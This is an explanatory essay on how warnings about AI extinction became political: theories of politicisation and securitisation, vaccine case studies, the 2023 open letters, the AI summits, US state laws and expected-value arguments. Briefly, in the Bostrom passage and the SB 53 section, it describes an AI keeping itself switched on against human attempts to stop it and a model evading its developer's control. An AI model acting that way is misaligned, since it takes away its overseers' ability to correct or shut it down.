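# The Politicisation of AI Risk: How Warnings of Existential Threat Became a Political Issue

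## What does it mean for a risk to become political?

The politicisation of AI risk is the process by which warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life became a subject of lobbying, legislation, election spending and party argument. Until about 2023, the warnings circulated mostly in a small scholarly literature. Since then, heads of government, company executives, newspaper editors and campaign donors have taken them up or attacked them. Whether the warnings are correct is a separate question from how people use them or use dismissals of them. A company with a selfish reason to call AI dangerous may still be right, as may a company with a selfish reason to call it safe.

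An *existential risk* is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The latter could happen even if people survived, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) sets out the basic case for counting AI among existential risks. The argument is that engineers can in principle build machines that far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless someone makes sure that those machines have goals compatible with human welfare, they may pursue other goals at our expense. Häggström finds the case strong, though he concedes that the part about goals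 is "not literally proven".

*AI safety* is the research community mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control over it. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers want it to have. Many of its members now doubt that work on alignment will be enough and want to slow the development of more capable systems as well. (The phrase also has a looser everyday meaning, roughly "keeping AI products from hurting people", which causes some confusion.)

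*AI ethics* is the research community mainly concerned with harms of AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Häggström's list also includes deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. He thinks AI ethics differs from AI safety mostly in emphasis, and much research on language models could belong to either field. Yet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, found on entering the field that the two communities "despise each other". The main grievance is the *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money or policy effort away from present harms. Häggström says his heart is on the safety side, which is a reason to treat his account of who is to blame for the quarrel with some caution.

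### Attention, actors and camps

*Politicisation* is the process by which a question becomes salient, draws in more actors and is fought over by opposed camps. Most of the work on measuring it comes from research on the European Union, where scholars wanted to know why a project that diplomats once ran quietly had become something voters shouted about. Grande and Hutter (2015), in *Authority transfer or membership conflict?*, examined 86 national debates over EU treaties and membership in six countries, from the 1970s to the late 2000s, and gave each a score:

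politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Salience is how much attention an issue gets, which they measured as the average number of newspaper articles per day around key dates. They measured actor expansion as the share of statements from outside the government. Polarisation runs from 0 to 1 and peaks when two camps of about equal strength take opposite positions. The score is salience multiplied by the sum of the other two, so a debate that no newspaper covers scores zero, however polarised it is. A debate with two articles a day, 30% of statements from outside government and polarisation of 0.2 would score 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0. That is high compared with the average of 0.26 across the 86 debates. The maximum was 1.87, for the French debate over the Maastricht Treaty.

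The three components are worth distinguishing because they don't always rise together. Grande and Hutter found only moderate correlations between them: 0.37 between salience and polarisation, 0.42 between salience and actor expansion, and 0.64 between polarisation and actor expansion. At a correlation of 0.37, differences in salience account for about 14% of the differences in polarisation.

Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre (2023), in *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, use examples to show that public attention and conflict don't always occur together. After a flood, everyone pays attention, but hardly anyone disputes that the government should restore power and provide first aid. When they wrote, experts and citizen groups were contesting autonomous weapons, but most of the public was not following the issue. Vaccine mandates during the coronavirus pandemic were both highly salient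 and highly contested, and Dür and colleagues call only this third issue politicised. By contrast, Grande and Hutter's formula can give a high score to a heavily covered debate with many participants even if they all agree, because it adds actor expansion to polarisation instead of requiring both. This seems like a flaw, at least to anyone who thinks politics requires disagreement.

Dür and colleagues leave the number of actors out of their definition. They argue that rising attention and contestation already reflect it, and they want to explain why new actors join in, which is hard to do if joining in is part of the definition. But the number of actors can grow without a rise in attention or contestation. For example, a consultation on fire safety in tower blocks could draw in unions, charities and universities that broadly agree and don't appear in the news. This would change who has a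 say, which may matter a great deal later, when something goes wrong and the participants stop agreeing.

Polarisation also need not follow party lines. A country can be evenly divided over an issue while every party has people on both sides. *Partisan polarisation* is the narrower case in which the views of different parties' supporters or politicians move further apart.

The size of a danger also does not determine how political it becomes. *A framework for studying the politicisation of immigration* (2015) begins with two attacks by Islamist militants in 2004. The Madrid bombings killed 191 people and injured 1,800, but Spain had hardly any public discussion of political Islam afterwards. In the Netherlands, the murder of one man, the film director Theo van Gogh, set off a furious debate about Islam and multiculturalism. The amount of public debate about a risk may therefore not reflect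 how serious it is.

### Doubt, frames and agendas

People also use "politicisation" for something quite different. Fowler and colleagues, in *Effects of politicized media coverage*, note that some researchers mean public controversy by it and others mean the exploitation of scientific uncertainty. The standard statement of the latter comes from Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*. On their definition, the *politicisation of science* has three ingredients:

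- There is a finding, or more often a body of findings close to a consensus, that researchers reached by sound methods.
- The finding carries some uncertainty, as all findings do.
- Someone stresses that uncertainty to cast doubt on the consensus, typically to advance an agenda and not for the sake of accuracy.

Politicians can do this, but so can interest groups or neighbours. They do not have to say anything false, since the statement "scientists are not certain" is nearly always true. Bolsen and Druckman therefore distinguish the tactic from misinformation.

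It also seems to work. In an earlier experiment that they describe, messages of this kind cancelled the persuasive effect of information from the US National Academy of Sciences and made people more anxious about a new energy technology. Their own survey experiments, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, tested two remedies. Warning people in advance to dismiss such claims reduced the damage. Correcting the claims afterwards also helped, but less.

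This definition fits the risk of extinction from AI awkwardly, because it presupposes a near-consensus for someone to undermine. Where experts disagree, stressing uncertainty may simply describe the field accurately. The definition is also one-sided, because it covers people who exaggerate doubt for political reasons but not people who hide it for such reasons, and a fair treatment of AI risk has to watch for both. The risk researcher Seth Baum's term *politicised scepticism*, which means doubt voiced publicly for some purpose other than understanding the question better, is similarly one-sided.

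*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out. One writer might treat software that rejects job applicants as discrimination, another as a cost saving, and a third as an early sign that people are handing decisions to machines they do not understand. All three may have their facts right, but they point to different causes and different laws. Bolsen and Druckman also distinguish framing from the politicisation of science, since a person can stress an energy policy's economic effects over its environmental ones without casting doubt on any finding.

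*Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they think of them. Newspapers and politicians have some of this influence, but events can outweigh it. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of President Biden's age, which became a pressing issue for many American voters after one poor debate performance in June 2024, regardless of what the parties wanted to discuss.

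### From ordinary politics to emergency

Warnings of extinction have a feature that most political claims lack: they are about survival. The best-known theory of what such claims do in politics is *securitisation* theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in full in a 1998 book. Securitisation means presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe the typical sequence, which goes like this:

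1. A *securitising actor* speaks. This may be a political leader, but also a government agency, a lobby or a pressure group.
2. The actor names a threat and a threatened object, the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. The object might be a state, a people or a civilisation. (In warnings about AI it is usually humanity.)
3. The actor argues that the threat is too urgent for normal procedures and calls for exceptional measures.
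4. An audience accepts or rejects both the description of the threat and the measures.
5. If the audience accepts, officials can do things that ordinary politics would not have let them do.

Before the audience responds, the speaker has made only a *securitising move*, which can fail. It is more likely to succeed when the speaker has standing and the circumstances are favourable.

Wæver built the idea on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, utterances that do something instead of describing something. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Wæver argued that a leader who calls something a matter of security both describes a threat and claims a right to act against it by special means. The theory does not address whether the threat is real, so showing that somebody has tried to securitise AI gives no reason to think AI harmless.

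Buzan and colleagues placed issues in three ordered categories: non-politicised, politicised and securitised. A non-politicised issue is not a matter for public decision. A politicised issue goes through ordinary debate and bargaining, while a securitised one leaves that process and is treated as an emergency. Buzan and colleagues mostly regarded securitisation as bad because it narrows the room for argument, and they preferred *desecuritisation*, the return of an issue to normal politics.

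This order of rising intensity fits a little awkwardly with the components that the EU scholars measure. If a securitising move succeeds completely, everyone attends to the issue and nobody contests the response. In Dür and colleagues' scheme, such an issue is like the flood, which is salient but barely contested, rather than the vaccine mandate. The step from politicised to securitised can therefore raise salience while lowering contestation. Someone who wants AI treated as an emergency and someone who wants a democratic argument about it may both welcome the headlines but disagree about whether the response should be open to debate.

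The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, point out that the founders never properly defined the audience or explained how an observer could tell that it had agreed. Often there are several audiences, and they disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but got the vote he needed in Parliament. One way to judge whether this was a successful securitisation is to separate moral support from formal support and look for the audience whose consent enables action. Some scholars go further and reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, on which the original definition depends.

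### Is politicisation a bad thing?

Many political theorists use "politicising" without the accusation it carries in ordinary speech. Wiesner (2025), in *Politicisation and Democracy*, defines politicisation as marking an issue as collectively relevant and therefore open to debate. This definition is much easier to meet than the EU scholars' definition, because a single act is enough. Her example is Greta Thunberg sitting down outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018 with a sign about a school strike. Dür and colleagues would call that contestation, and would call it politicisation only if other people took notice.

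Wiesner argues that representative democracy needs acts like this, because elections and parliaments favour large parties and the issues those parties already care about, and people outside them need some way to force a subject onto the agenda. This argument is strongest for questions of value. No experiment can settle how much economic growth a society should give up for a small reduction in the chance of disaster, or who should bear the loss. In a democracy, citizens expect to argue about such questions before anyone decides them. But Wiesner does not think the results are always good, and nobody can know beforehand which way an issue will go once it is open to debate. Her other example is the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which she counts as politicisation directed against democracy.

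The case against politicisation comes from psychology and concerns questions of fact. When a position on a risk becomes a badge of group membership, people have a reason to accept or reject evidence according to what their group believes, because being wrong about the risk does an individual almost no harm, while breaking with friends does a lot. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, the legal scholar Kahan reports experiments on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. People selectively believed information about the vaccine's risks and benefits, in line with their cultural outlook. Those with different outlooks became more divided when they saw signs of group conflict over it. A news report could have this effect, and so could merely varying the appearance of the fictional advocates who made the arguments.

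Bolsen and Druckman describe a related experiment that involved no group conflict. People first saw either a favourable or an unfavourable message about genetically modified food. About ten days later, the same people received new information, including neutral material about economics. Whichever message they had seen first, they took the neutral material as support for their view. Psychologists call this *directional motivated reasoning*. It is common but not inevitable. In another study, on energy policy, it disappeared when the researchers told people they would have to justify their opinions.

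I think these judgements are compatible, or would be if people kept facts and values in separate boxes — which they do not.

How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is a factual question, but what to sacrifice to reduce the risk depends on people's values. A heated argument over what to sacrifice can also divide people into camps over how likely a catastrophe is.

### Two vaccines

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines show how these terms apply. *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines* notes that both viruses spread through intimate contact (hepatitis B also through blood), that both can cause cancer, and that both vaccines work by blocking infection. Yet in the United States the hepatitis B vaccine became a routine childhood requirement with little controversy, while political dispute over the HPV vaccine blocked mandates in nearly every state legislature.

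*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the difference to how each vaccine was introduced. Public health administrators added the hepatitis B vaccine to most states' schedules, out of public view. For the HPV vaccine, according to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, the manufacturer Merck ran a high-profile national campaign for legislatures to pass mandates. In the terms above, Merck set the agenda. Salience rose as the vaccine became news, and legislators, governors and campaigners joined a decision that had belonged to health officials. Polarisation followed, encouraged by coverage in which rival experts visibly belonged to opposing cultural groups. The framing also changed, from a vaccine against cancer to one that also protected adolescent girls against a sexually transmitted infection, and some people feared that it would encourage unsafe sex.

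Bolsen and Druckman's definition of politicising science would cover a campaigner who played up the ordinary uncertainty in sound safety trials to defeat a mandate, but not a parent who accepted the trials and thought the choice belonged to families. Much of the opposition may be of the parent's kind. An interviewee in *Context-specific strategies for enhancing HPV vaccination* said that people objected more to the mandate than to the vaccine. HPV vaccination stayed politicised and was never securitised. The governor of Texas did order vaccination without waiting for the legislature, which then repealed the order, but nobody successfully argued that national survival was at stake.

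Both judgements of politicisation also apply here. Whether a state may require this vaccine for schoolchildren is a fair question for elected politicians. But the Cultural Cognition Project argues that the fight left a stigma that still put off states and parents about ten years after it died down. Comparing two vaccines cannot prove that Merck's campaign caused the fight, because they differ in other ways, including the age at which children now get them, and the HPV vaccine might have caused a row however it was introduced.

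The hepatitis B vaccine, which once drew little controversy, has become contested too. In December 2025 a panel of federal advisers voted to end the recommendation that all newborns receive it, a decision now on hold during legal challenges. *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026) reports that the share of babies vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026. In *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, Masters (2026), lead author on the study behind those figures, dates the start of the decline to mid-2023 and links it to vaccine hesitancy. That was more than two years before the vote, so the vote cannot have started the decline, though it may have made it worse.

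### How to recognise it

Salience is the easiest component to observe. Researchers count newspaper articles, parliamentary questions and campaign statements, or ask voters which problems matter most to them. But these counts depend on the sources chosen. Grande and Hutter used one quality newspaper per country, and Wiesner warns that research centred on parliaments and the mainstream press misses issues that people outside those institutions are still trying to get onto the agenda.

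The signs that more actors are becoming involved are a growing share of statements from outside government, new kinds of organisation lobbying or going to court, and decisions moving from an agency to a legislature. The signs of polarisation are positions moving apart and fewer actors holding positions in the middle. Researchers need responses to the same survey question, or comparable votes, from more than one date to establish partisan polarisation, because a single poll can show a gap between parties but not whether it is widening.

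The content of coverage also changes. *Content analysis of digital media coverage of the human papillomavirus vaccine* examined 34 articles about a school vaccination requirement in Puerto Rico. The articles mostly described the policy in 2017 and the controversies around it in 2018.

The politicisation of science is harder to spot, because it depends partly on motive. One useful check is whether a speaker who stresses uncertainty does so equally when it weakens their own side's case. Even a clear failure on this check is evidence only about the speaker, not about the size of the risk.

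Someone trying to securitise a risk speaks of survival and urgency and asks for powers or procedures outside the normal ones. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it, and the evidence for that is a vote, a decree that goes unchallenged or a change of policy. Policies change by degrees, so observers will often disagree about whether a change was big enough to count.

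## How did AI extinction move from philosophy papers to government agendas?

The argument that AI could end human life is about sixty years old, and for most of that time governments could ignore it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) set out the core of the argument. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage.

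Much of the paper is about how the brain stores memory and meaning, and it does not predict extinction. Good thought the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most later writing on AI risk is about what happens if the machine is not that docile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this speculation into a field of study. In a 2002 paper he defined existential risk and listed badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war and engineered disease, a comparison that politicians would repeat two decades later. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described how a machine might become dangerous even if nobody designed it to be malicious. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells the best-known example, in which somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making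 paper clips and it takes resources from everything else. People would want to stop it, which would mean fewer paper clips, so the system has to stay switched on to meet its goal, and humans become a threat to that goal.

Famous people brought the idea into the newspapers. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of machines "out-manipulating human leaders". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) date Elon Musk's phrase "our biggest existential threat" and his remark about summoning a demon to the same year. The demon is easier to remember than Bostrom's paper clips, but it leaves out his reasoning and suggests malice, which his argument does not need.

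These people made modest requests. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. Many AI researchers were unconcerned. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, reportedly compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The most consequential product of this period may have been OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded that December with the stated aim of developing AI safely.

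### A letter and a sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people who had never heard of Bostrom could talk to a machine that wrote passable essays. British research groups had lobbied ministers about existential risk for years with little success. Their argument had barely changed since 2014, so ChatGPT probably did more to win ministers' attention than any improvement in the argument.

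The first attempt to use the moment was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the aim was not to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

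The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take over even fulfilling jobs, whether people should build minds that might replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The footnotes cite Bostrom alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that became a central text of AI ethics. The institute was trying to cover both present and future harms with one demand.

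The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. No leading lab paused, but the letter helped start an argument. The following week, a VentureBeat columnist wrote that AI debates had "veered toward the political", noting that a US senator had just warned that the country was not ready, campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI, and Italy had banned ChatGPT. Salience and the range of actors involved were both growing, and these are two of the three components of politicisation that Grande and Hutter measure.

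On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

This sentence added extinction and dropped almost everything in the March letter, including the moratorium, the regulators, the jobs and the propaganda. It was easy to sign because it contained no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no demand on anyone in particular. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. US congressman Ted Lieu and the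 environmental writer Bill McKibben also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Signing committed the three chief executives to nothing, and their companies went on training larger models.

The organisers openly set out to shape the agenda, and they succeeded. *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the sentence, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that a respectable person can voice in public. The organisers also wanted experts who privately worried to see how many others did.

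The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was useful because governments already employ people to deal with both. The center also drew a remedy from it, arguing that a world able to cooperate on nuclear risk could do the same for AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, invoked the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. But the comparison was loose. The signatories called reducing the risk of AI extinction a priority without claiming that extinction was as likely as another pandemic, and most pandemics would not be existential risks at all. A politician could quote the sentence in support of anything from a research grant to a ban.

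In the press release, the center also called it "crucial" to address harms that AI was already causing, but the sentence itself did not mention those harms, so the point did not spread with it.

### The leaders who quoted it

The British government moved first. Its March 2023 white paper on AI had discussed existential risk only briefly, describing it as high impact but low probability. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The meeting took place six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the discussion, though some of the same people were involved in both.

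Advisers also mattered. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth published a widely read essay against the race to "God-like AI", and in June he became chair of the government's new £100 million AI taskforce. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms, helped to design the taskforce and later led negotiations at the summit. Many of the organisations around them had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and counts AI among its main causes.

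The movement was active in Washington too. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher, who asked not to be named for fear of losing funding, as saying that constant messaging had led policy people to take the danger for granted. The researcher complained that Washington had passed over the work of asking whether there is a risk in the first place. One anonymous source is weak evidence about Washington as a whole, but the complaint is specific and would be fair even if the danger were real.

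On 13 September, the president of the European Commission quoted the extinction sentence in full to the European Parliament as an example of "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then called for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and access to European supercomputers for start-ups. The speech shows that catastrophic stories about AI were shaping what politicians said, though Bareis and colleagues treat it as evidence that they were shaping policy. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mostly to deal with risks from particular uses of AI, and giving start-ups supercomputer time does not protect against extinction. The warning added urgency to plans that von der Leyen largely had already.

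Six weeks later, Sunak treated the claim more carefully in a speech at the Royal Society. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) quoted the same sentence, but placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", added that some experts thought it would never happen, and said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". His reason for acting anyway was that so many of the biggest developers of the technology were themselves warning about it. This is the clearest evidence that the chief executives' signatures influenced a head of government. Yet the policy that followed was an AI Safety Institute to test models, an expert panel and a summit, and Sunak explicitly refused to "rush to regulate".

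The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Good's wartime workplace. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration dropped the words "extinction" and "existential". It referred instead to misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and a long list of other concerns, including bias and privacy.

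The summit's outcome was more modest than the headlines suggested, but it covered more kinds of risk than critics had feared. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that delegates found current systems "do not present an existential risk". Clifford later said in evidence to the UK Parliament that unacceptable bias in an AI system counted as a safety risk. But most of the civil society groups in town had not been invited, so they met at the British Library. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, took their side in a speech at the American embassy. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

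Sunak claimed that the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023), but they were not binding. The expert panel's lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first appeared in full in January 2025.

### From safety to action to impact

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This voluntary promise was the closest any of these meetings came to limiting what companies may build.

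France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. JD Vance, the new US vice president, told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was unclear on global governance and contained too little on national security.

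Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Vance's Paris speech makes that hard to accept, unless hostile attention to the subject also counts.

The German liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the change in mood to rivalry with China and a backlash after the promised superintelligence failed to appear. The rivalry is the better explanation. Few of those who warned in 2023 had predicted catastrophe by 2025, so people could learn little from its absence, while DeepSeek's model gave every government a reason to fear falling behind. Brookings welcomed the change because it considered other AI harms more urgent, and argued that AI firms were not very close to building systems that could threaten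 humanity. Progress since then has made the second claim outdated.

The EU retreated as well. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and Bengio chaired a group drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models. But the Commission soon promised to cut companies' reporting burdens. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

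India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, completed the summits' move away from catastrophic risk. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a shift from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits. The summit's declaration, reproduced in full in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), has seven themes, including access to computing, skills, science and energy efficiency. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". Its closest equivalent to the Bletchley declaration's language on catastrophic harm is a remark that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

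Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the declaration, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, later put the total at 91. Both the United States and Britain signed this time. Signing was easier because the text imposed no obligations, but the longer list also reflects a change in who was setting the agenda. For countries without reliable data centres, getting access to AI is a more immediate problem than losing control of it.

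Companies also made promises in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments under the heading of safety, one to share data on how people use AI and the other to test models in more languages. These are very different from the promise made in Seoul not to build something too dangerous.

Campaigners went in the opposite direction. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The call has drawn more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 puts the replacement of workers and the concentration of power first, bringing back some of the concerns that the extinction sentence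 left out.

### From extinction to fifty deaths

In the United States, individual states put the idea into law. At the federal level, President Biden issued an executive order just before the Bletchley summit that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

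California had already tried to go further. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them over "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model had helped someone make. The extinction statement had imposed no obligations, and the coalition behind it split over a bill that did. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a safety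 measure in fifteen months.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might do as much damage, and that it could give the public a false sense of security, but he did not dismiss the danger. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation offers SB 1047 as perhaps the best example of wealthy donors' influence over AI policy, even though the bill failed.

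Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose report shaped a milder successor, SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. The law relies on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, and many industrial accidents exceed it. But one of the causes the definition lists is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which puts the old worry about the docile machine into Californian law at a much smaller scale.

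New York and Illinois followed. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, a requirement that had failed in California with SB 1047.

| Law | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, yearly audits, liability |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
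| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Federal law could override each of these state laws, which is known as *preemption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Governors and child-safety campaigners objected, many of them Republicans with little interest in extinction. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed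 that autumn.

Trump tried another way in December 2025. He used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in August 2026.

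## What changes when AI is called an existential threat?

Officials can compare California's threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries with road accidents and factory fires, but extinction is much harder to compare with anything. People who call AI an existential threat usually also want their audience to accept that the danger should come before almost everything else, and that ordinary politics may be too slow to deal with it. The label doesn't establish either claim. The first depends on a calculation with disputed inputs, and the second is a securitising move, which an audience can refuse.

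### A small chance of an enormous loss

The case for prioritising existential threats usually relies on *expected value*, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability gives a large expected loss.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes the best-known version, which comes from Bostrom. He argues that if there is just a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point does a hundred billion times more good than saving a billion people. (His figures actually give an expected gain of 10³² lives, a trillion times more than he says, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A population of 10⁵⁴ depends on our descendants settling space and turning planets and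 stars into computers that run simulated minds. The paper cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth.

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. Better hospital hygiene would certainly save 12,000 lives. Research on controlling AI would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 1 million), and the hospital programme ranks higher.

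The table changes one assumption at a time. In the cases that count future people, 100 million are born each year for 100 million years, a total of 10¹⁶.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved by AI research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by one in a million, only living people count | 8,000 | Hospitals |
| Risk falls by one in 100,000 instead | 80,000 | AI research |
| Risk falls by one in ten million instead | 800 | Hospitals |
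| Future people count as much as living ones | 10 billion | AI research |
| Future people count, discounted at 1% a year | 18,000 | AI research |
| Future people count, discounted at 3% a year | About 11,300 | Hospitals |

A *discount rate* makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. At 1% a year, the future births are worth 10 billion present lives (100 million ÷ 0.01), and at 3% about 3.3 billion. Adding the eight billion people alive now and dividing by a million gives the figures in the table. Changing the rate from 1% to 3% reverses the decision, and most voters have never heard of discount rates.

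Counting future people in full makes the probability almost irrelevant, because the hospitals would then be the better choice only if the research cut the risk by less than about one in 800 billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a research programme that precisely, or even be sure that the effect is good, since research meant to make AI safer might also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the programme raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected harm would be as enormous as the expected benefit of lowering it by the same amount. Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger *response risk* and think the field has neglected it.

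Some of the inputs are questions of fact, though data on them are poor: how likely extinction is, how far a programme would change that likelihood, and how many people would otherwise live. Others are questions of value, such as whether it is bad that a possible person never exists, and whether a life should count for less merely because it comes later. Discount rates can mix facts with values, because part of a rate may reflect the chance that something else would have wiped out those future people anyway.

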